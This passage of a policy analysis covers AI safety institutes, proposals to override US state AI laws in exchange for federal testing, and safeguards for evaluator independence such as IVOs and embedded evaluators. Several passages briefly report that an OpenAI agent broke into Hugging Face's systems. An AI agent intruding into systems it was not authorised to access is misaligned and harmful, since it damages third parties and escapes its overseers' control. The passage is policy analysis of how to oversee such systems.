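Political control would be easiest to distinguish from industry capture if the government were in a dispute with one developer. An institute captured by the industry would tend to protect all its major partners, whereas officials with political control might publish a damaging report about a company they disliked and withhold a similar report about one they favored. The administration's disputes with Anthropic make such selective publication a realistic concern, although CAISI has not published a stand-alone report on any Anthropic model under the current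 administration.

A law that guaranteed access to models would protect an institute from a developer's retaliation, but not from an order by its own government not to publish. To be protected from such an order, the institute would also need a legal right to publish, with limits on what officials could remove on security grounds.

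## Federal testing offered in exchange for overriding state AI laws

In 2025 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would exempt companies from state laws on the safety of frontier models if they voluntarily let the federal government test their models. Bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would also override state laws, which is known as preemption, but not as a reward for accepting government tests.

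### OpenAI's two proposals

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed this exchange in a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025. The Commerce Department would run a "purely voluntary" partnership with AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. The government could test models on secure federal premises and learn about their risks and abilities. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". His example was SB 1047, a California bill the governor had vetoed in 2024. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

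The submission acknowledges in a footnote that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress. It doesn't specify which tests a company would have to accept, whether a bad result would matter or whether a company that left would lose its protection. Under the proposal as written, a developer could join, do badly on every test and remain exempt from the state laws.

That August, OpenAI tried a different route in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked the state to treat developers as complying with its rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI or "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". This plan didn't need Congress, because California would have waived its own rules.

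Under the letter's terms, a company would qualify by signing an agreement, regardless of what the tests later found. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, reportedly non-binding, so it would have qualified immediately. The following month, Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which contains no exemption for companies that sign a federal testing agreement.

### Attempts to block state laws outright

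Others in Washington tried to remove state AI laws without asking developers for anything in return. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against a measure to pause such laws. Republicans then failed to add similar language to a defense bill in December, and President Trump instead signed an executive order seeking to limit state AI regulation.

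The order promised action against "the most onerous and excessive laws" until a national standard existed, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). It also directed officials to draft recommendations for a federal law. The recommendations, which the White House released in March 2026, included preempting certain state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

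None of these measures is known to have required federal testing. They weakened the incentive in OpenAI's proposal, because a developer has little reason to accept tests in exchange for relief from state laws that Congress might grant without them.

### The bills of 2026

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft includes a voluntary federal testing program and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

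The draft would also have established CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could override state measures on frontier developers: laws in California and New York, and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois. Trahan's office said the ban would also override a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

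The draft contained both parts of OpenAI's exchange, federal testing and an override of state AI laws, but the published summaries don't describe either as a condition of the other. A developer would apparently have gained the same relief from state laws even if it refused every federal test.

By then OpenAI was asking for something different too. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, also from June, called for transparency and independent oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI now wanted "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the three states' laws into federal law.

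Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers could not opt out, and their duties would grow with their size:

- **Frontier developers**, which train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents.
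- **Large frontier developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An outside auditor checks each year whether they have followed it.
- **Very large frontier developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It reports at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate.

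The bill doesn't mention CAISI or require routine government testing, so it only replaces state duties with federal ones. This is very different from the deal OpenAI proposed in 2025.

A developer that refused to hire an IVO or give it access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A bad assessment would not automatically lead to a penalty. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it had addressed or planned to address the problems, and the IVO would then judge whether that was enough. Commerce Department regulations would have to specify when corrective action is required. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days and then issue renewable 90-day orders.

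LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as in committee in September. That month, one representative was pushing for a committee vote and for new rules on containing models, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There appears to be no report of a House vote on the FRONTIER Act since.

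### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the pact but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026).

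No public evidence links the Accord to preemption. Basu's account includes only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", and a pact between a president and six companies can't override state law. The Accord could still help the case for preemption in Congress if lawmakers came to see the companies' own audits as a substitute for duties under state law. The Trump adviser David Sacks was already citing the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

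The proposals and bills differ most in what a developer would have to do to escape state law:

| Text | Testing or checks | Who does them | State laws overridden | If a developer leaves or fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Voluntary | A Commerce Department body | Laws on frontier model security, for participants only | Not specified | Proposal |
| OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | Voluntary | CAISI, unless the company signed the EU code instead | California's frontier rules, for companies that sign | Not specified | Not adopted in SB 53 |
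| Attempts to block state laws, 2025 | None known | Nobody | Many state AI laws | Not applicable | Failed in Congress; executive order signed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Voluntary federal testing | CAISI, with separate assessments by IVOs | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | No loss of relief described | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mandatory outside checks | Private auditors and IVOs | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Cannot leave; penalties and emergency orders | In committee in September 2026 |

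### What would remain of California's law

SB 53 shows what a large developer stands to gain from preemption. The table compares its main duties with those in the FRONTIER Act.

| Duty of a large developer under SB 53 | Could California still enforce it? | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Probably not | Same duty, with a yearly outside audit |
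| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Probably not | Similar duty |
| Regularly send the state a summary of risks from models used inside the company | Probably not | Similar summary, sent to the Commerce Department |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Probably not | Report within 72 hours |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not, though general fraud laws would remain | Ban on knowingly false statements in reports on new models |
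| Protect employees who report dangers and give them an anonymous channel | Probably yes | None |

California would probably lose five of the six duties, but each has a federal replacement, and some of the replacements are stricter. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue under the federal law, although a lawsuit by the US Attorney General would put theirs on hold. Illinois would probably lose the yearly audits that its SB 315 requires from 2028, but the FRONTIER Act would replace those too. Kalkar and colleagues list the Illinois audits among the few state mandates for independent checks.

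If California had accepted OpenAI's 2025 request, a company could have avoided SB 53's frontier safety duties by signing an agreement with CAISI. No public text shows that such an agreement would have required the company to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

The "probably" in the table reflects an ambiguity in the bill. The bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers, but it doesn't define "new". A court might decide that duties already in force are not new, in which case SB 53 would survive. But the ban on enforcement suggests that the drafters wanted to displace existing laws.

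The bill sets no separate start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have at least a year to publish their federal safety plans. During that time, California might be unable to punish a company for breaking the plan it had published under SB 53.

Preemption would also cover more companies than the new duties would. States could not require a safety plan from a company that spends too little on AI to count as "large", and federal law would not require one either. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law before any government could apply these duties to them.

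### Arguments for and against

Supporters want companies to follow one national standard. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". In his 2025 submission, Lehane counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. That figure overstates the problem for frontier developers, because it covers AI bills on every subject and many bills never become law. When the June draft appeared, only California and New York had enacted laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, and Illinois was about to. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft included many of the three states' provisions. The case for uniformity will be stronger if many more states adopt conflicting rules.

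OpenAI's other main argument was that the federal government has expertise the states lack. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane wrote that federal bodies can do tests "that a state simply cannot do", because the tests require sensitive information and knowledge of national security. This is a good reason for CAISI to test whether models can help with nuclear or biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to remove the duties California places on developers, because SB 53 doesn't require the state to test models. A test before release also can't reveal that someone stole the model six months later or that the company stopped following its own safety plan, which incident reports and audits are meant to expose.

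Opponents object most to what the public would lose. The exchange OpenAI proposed in 2025 would have replaced duties that a state could enforce in court with tests by a body that can't penalize anyone. The developer could also have influenced those tests by choosing which version of the model to supply and when. The public would no longer have had a company's published safety plan, and the test results might have stayed private.

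This objection is weaker against the 2026 bills, which include duties of their own. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by limiting preemption to three subjects, though it drops the draft's three-year limit. Some industry groups opposed the June draft, as did civil society groups and labor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

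Commenting on OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could pass preemption quickly, while evaluation methods and certified assessors would take years to develop. State laws might then be overridden before a working replacement existed. Congress was also drafting these rules without access to the administration's secret testing framework, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained.

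### Why legal relief raises the risk of capture

Developers have more reason to influence a test if a favorable result frees them from legal duties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reputational benefit of a favorable result is worth 2 to a developer, and that trying to influence the test through lobbying or job offers would cost 5. The developer has no reason to try. If a favorable result also removed state duties that cost the developer 10, it would be worth 12. Even with only a 50% chance of success, the expected gain from trying to influence the test would then be 6, which is more than the cost of 5.

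CAISI would then have something valuable to give the industry, as Stigler's theory assumes. Smaller companies that could not afford the tests would still be subject to state law.

The same relief could protect an institute from retaliation. In the earlier access example, a developer gained 3 by refusing access because it avoided future criticism. If it also lost legal relief worth 10, refusing would leave it 7 worse off. The institute could then publish a critical report with less fear of losing access to the next model. But this works only if the developer loses the relief when it withdraws access, and neither of OpenAI's proposals included that condition. A company that kept its exemption after ending access could still threaten to withhold its models.

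Ending a company's exemption would also be a political decision. The Commerce Secretary could threaten to withdraw an exemption from a company the administration disliked, or renew one for a company that had failed its tests. Whenever CAISI's staff wrote a report that affected an exemption, they would have to expect pressure from their own department as well as from developers.

The public would also have more to lose from a captured institute. Now, if CAISI tests a model too leniently, the developer still must follow state law. Under OpenAI's exchange, a lenient test could leave the developer without a serious federal check or any state duties. The public might then be better off with no institute, which is how Carpenter and Moss define strong capture.

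The FRONTIER Act avoids this danger because preemption doesn't depend on any test result. But the largest developers would choose their own IVO, so they would have a reason to look for a lenient one. States could no longer require a second assessment from an auditor the developer had not chosen.

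## Safeguards proposed to keep institutes independent

Most of the detailed proposals are meant for private evaluators, not government institutes. Many would also suit institutes, because they depend on developers in similar ways. The table groups the main safeguards by the type of dependence they would reduce. "None known" means there appears to be no public example.

| Dependence | Safeguard | Main cost | Closest example at the UK or US institute |
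|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to test | Needs a law; companies may offer only the minimum | None |
| Access | Public register of refusals | Could reveal unreleased models | None known |
| Access | Shared testing by several institutes | More people hold secrets | Joint UK-US tests |
| Publication | Published agreements | Small, if secrets go in a private annex | Three UK MoUs, without testing terms |
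| Publication | Time limit on the developer's review | Less time to catch mistakes | None known |
| Publication | Right to publish after the review | Developers may share less | None known |
| Publication | Regular reports to legislators | Risk of leaks | Ministers' answers to questions in Parliament |
| Staff | Waiting period before joining a developer | Harder recruitment | None known |
| Staff | Disclosure and a ban on shares | Fewer candidates | UK AISI's chair sold most of his AI stakes |
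| Money | Levy on developers | Needs a law; ties the budget to the industry | None; taxpayers fund both institutes |
| Judgment | Separate teams for helping and assessing | Splits scarce specialists | None known |
| Judgment | Re-checks by a second body | Needs the same model version twice | METR's review of UK AISI's July incident |
| Judgment | Independent board | Slower decisions | UK AISI's advisory board |

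### Access

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access as one of the gaps in Britain's framework. The EU already has this power under Article 92 of its AI Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to the model through an interface or its source code. If a company refuses access, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

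The EU office can use its testing power only to check compliance when a company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is less useful for testing models before release. The office is also part of the Commission, so its right to test does not make it independent of political superiors.

A law would also have to settle how much access is enough. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, reports that there is still no shared working definition of access. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding what access a tester gets. Before starting, the tester would list the evidence it needs. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. EU rules for online platforms already let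 companies propose alternatives when researchers request data.

If evidence was still missing, the tester could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could no longer obtain a favorable result by withholding information. An institute could adopt this rule without a new law.

A register of refusals would not need power over developers either. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans something similar for its work inside OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An institute could publish the same facts once a model was on sale. How much a register would deter refusals is uncertain. UK AISI regained access within weeks of the September 2026 press reports, but a minister was also lobbying Washington at the time.

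Shared testing would make it harder for a developer to shut out one institute while cooperating with another. Araujo and colleagues suggested that core members of the international network could share most information and accept limits on what they do, while outer members would see less and have more freedom. They also noted that it is unclear how information would flow between an institute that only does research and one inside a regulator. A developer might withhold a model from the research institute to keep evidence from the regulator. The US request of 2026 exposed another weakness, which is that a government with influence over the developers could cut off every other member.

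### Publication

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The document calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. It would let companies ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

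The letter does not specify how many days the review may last. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a 30-day review would take about half the time between releases. A shorter limit gives the developer less chance to correct an error before publication, but the institute can still correct its report afterward.

Intellectual property is the hardest of the permitted grounds to police. A person with knowledge of past dealings with developers told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). A time limit does little if the developer makes the final decision on what counts as intellectual property. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel that took no part in the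 original test and keeping unresolved disagreements visible in the record.

When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published its original review, an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and an appendix on the differences, so readers could check whether its judgment had softened (METR (2026)). But in an earlier review, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that its assessment was likely to depend on. A right to publish conclusions is therefore less useful without some right to publish the evidence for them.

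Publishing the agreements is the easiest of these reforms. OpenAI has already described the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers, so governments would find it hard to argue that such terms are too sensitive to disclose.

Reports to legislators would help most when a government wants to suppress its own institute's findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving regulators and courts the full findings of private evaluators where needed, but giving legislators only anonymous, combined results. Such results would not reveal that a minister had suppressed a report on one model. Transluce has a stronger arrangement at OpenAI, where a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. A legislative committee with security clearance could receive an institute's full findings in the same way.

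### Staff

There is little dispute that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they test. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold equity. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says it wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Applied to an institute, this rule would cover ordinary testers too.

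Waiting periods are more contentious because they cost people money. Someone who had to wait a year between leaving an institute and joining a developer could lose far more than the institute pays, so they might never take the institute job. The government could pay people during the wait, at least the few who had evaluated their future employer's models.

Developers are also interested in restricting evaluators' movement, but to protect trade secrets. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working inside two competing companies at the same time. This would not stop an evaluator from testing a future employer too leniently.

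Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who overlap heavily with developers' staff and often hold the same ideas about which risks matter. Rules on shareholdings or jobs would not address this shared outlook. The AI Evaluator Forum proposes bringing in several organizations with different expertise and letting them publish their disagreements. An institute could do this with outside reviewers, but developers would have to agree to more people being involved.

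### Money

A levy would mainly protect the institutes' budgets from politicians. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for private evaluators. A separately governed administrator would collect fees, choose the tester and pay for completed work, whatever the findings. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original tester could veto.

American law already uses central payment in some other industries. Public companies pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund government review of their products. The Gujarat trial also supports central payment, though it tested it only in combination with other changes.

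A voluntary fund would protect an institute's independence less than a compulsory levy on developers. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments. A levy avoids this problem, although a handful of developers would pay most of it and could lobby over the rate. An institute would be safest if the law fixed the rate for several years and the legislature could not easily divert the money.

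### Judgment

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar private evaluators from selling repairs or advice to companies they evaluate. An institute could apply the principle by having separate teams help developers improve their safeguards and judge the result, both of which UK AISI's Safeguards team has done. The team judging the result would lack some inside knowledge, but it would be less likely to share the other team's blind spots or to defend its work.

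A second body could also check samples of an institute's work. Kalkar and colleagues describe such a scheme for private evaluators, in which an oversight body would examine a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It could accept an evaluation, require corrections or find it seriously deficient. The Gujarat package also included random re-checks. For AI models, the checker could often start with the institute's records and repeat a test only if it found reason to doubt the results, so it would need new access to the models less often.

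The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors to the US government's classified tests, drawn from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The NSA's director has authority to set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and to decide which models meet it, and no outside expert checks for mistakes. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. They also have secure facilities and suitable staff. The extra stage of review would take time. The centers would be independent of the companies but not of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and also contains the NSA.

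An independent board could protect an institute from both the government and AI developers if it appointed the director and had the final say on publication. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, is a partial precedent. Its research and review committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. UK AISI's board is advisory, and a stronger one would probably need a law to stop ministers from overruling it.

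In the United States, even a law might not keep an institute independent. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is one reason it calls for private auditors to do the testing.

### Independent verification organizations

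An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body outside government, so a minister can't simply order it to stop publishing. States have begun to write laws for IVOs, but few of these laws require a developer to use one:

| State law | What it does | Must developers accept a check? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods; would-be IVOs need the designation by 2028 | No |
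| California AB 1405, September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222, May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs | No |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits from 2028, though not by licensed IVOs | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
| Virginia HB 797, April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful | No |

SB 813 addresses the quality of evaluators but does not give them access to developers' models. A designated independent verification organization would still need an invitation from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make such evaluations compulsory for the largest developers and would also override some state laws.

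Letting developers choose their evaluator is the most obvious route to capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Kalkar and colleagues expect IVOs that depend on repeat business to face the same pressure to please clients.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect even if every IVO is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault that each of three IVOs, working independently, would find 70% of the time. If a neutral body assigns one of them, the model wrongly passes 30% of the time. If the developer can hire all three and publish only the best result, the model wrongly passes unless all three find the fault:

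1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A law could prevent much of this by requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissions, but the developer could still pick the independent verification organization with the weakest methods. Connecticut's pilot gives developers another reason to do so, because a company that passes can use the result to support its case in civil lawsuits.

IVOs could also be captured through the choice of risks they cover. Kalkar and colleagues criticize current laws for focusing on catastrophes and neglecting everyday harms, which they see as accepting the developers' agenda. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is high, but a focus on catastrophes is not itself evidence of capture, since governments have their own reasons to worry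 about biological weapons. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, runs Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain work from a broader mandate.

### The proposed clearinghouse

The federal clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose would stop developers from choosing their auditors. It would accredit audit firms, assign them to audits and fund the system with industry fees. Auditors would have less reason to please a particular developer, because the developer could not rehire or replace them.

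But the fees would be optional, so a developer that expected strict audits could stay out, and one that had joined could threaten to leave. If four developers paid equal fees, losing one would cut the clearinghouse's fee income by 25%. To avoid that loss, its managers might assign more lenient auditors, even if no auditor had done anything wrong. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by making payment compulsory and letting companies challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications.

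A federal clearinghouse would also face the political pressure that led its proposers to look outside government. Officials could influence which firms it accredited or which auditor it sent to a company the administration disliked. Published rules for assigning audits, or random assignment among qualified firms, would make this harder.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". The promises followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

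Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and outsiders need to know whether the company's monitoring covers that use. Embedded evaluators could therefore see risks that an institute's pre-deployment evaluation misses.

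The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publishing. On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. According to Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions.

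Two days later Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to create a full evaluation practice. This partnership looks hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

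OpenAI named four evaluators in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce published its terms in the most detail, so they can be compared with the Forum's conditions:

| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access like that of senior staff doing similar work | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
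| Full editorial control | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI may request redactions |
| Redactions only for a limited time and on narrow grounds | Covers intellectual property "and other non-public information"; no published results on internal-only models |
| No payment that depends on findings | No payment at all, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can take concerns to the board's safety committee |
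| Protection from retaliation | None among the published terms |

Transluce itself said this was not comparable to employee-like access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially restrictive because internal use was a main reason for embedding evaluators.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A government institute could use a similar rule to disclose that a developer had blocked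 publication of some information without revealing the information itself.

Critics argued that OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Tomek Korbak, formerly of UK AISI and recently fired by OpenAI, called the original pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to reach a conclusion on its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During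 AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Embedded evaluators can be captured much as an institute can. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, although it may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce also hopes for broader access in early 2027 under terms the two sides have not settled, so an unwelcome report could lead OpenAI to refuse that access. Evaluators who work in the same office as a developer's engineers may come to share their views, as Kwak found with bank regulators. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

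Even so, close access has not prevented unwelcome reports. NPR noted that a recent METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had caused alarm about self-improving AI. Institutes could compare their findings with such reports. But a developer could cite its embedded evaluators as a reason to refuse a government test. The AI Evaluator Forum warned against treating embedded evaluators as a replacement for other oversight.

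### The cost in access and speed

Stricter independence could make developers less willing to cooperate. Araujo and colleagues noted that companies want to protect their secrets and avoid different requirements in every country. Giving institutes a right to publish might make engineers less candid. Separate teams, second checks and arbitration would slow testing.

Giving outside evaluators access to AI models does carry security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after a test ends. The study had Google's support and did not cover access by government regulators. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they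 obtained nothing sensitive.

Hurel and colleagues argue that these risks call for shared rules rather than refusing access. Without such rules, developers restrict access and evaluators can't do useful work. Their proposals include standard levels of access with matching security controls. These controls would not conflict with a right to publish, since a tester can work on a secure computer inside the company and still control the wording of its own conclusions.

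Delays are harder to avoid, but most of the safeguards don't have to delay a release. A levy and bans on owning shares apply before a test begins, and re-checks, the register and any disputed details of a report can wait until after launch.

Losing access to models could still matter more than being able to publish more of the findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute finds 5 faults in each model it tests. Under voluntary terms, it tests 10 models a year and can publish 20% of the faults, so it finds 50 and publishes 10. If it insists on a right to publish, it can publish 90% of the faults but developers supply only 6 models, so it finds 30 and publishes 27.

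| | Models tested | Faults found | Faults published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, limited publication | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Voluntary access, right to publish | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| Legal access, right to publish | 10 | 50 | 45 |

If institutes have only a right to publish, the public learns of 17 more faults than under the voluntary arrangement, but developers hear of 20 fewer that they could have fixed. Someone who cares mostly about repairs might reasonably prefer the voluntary arrangement. A legal right to test removes most of this trade-off, as long as the law also protects the quality of access, which is a reason to secure access by law before, or together with, a right to publish.
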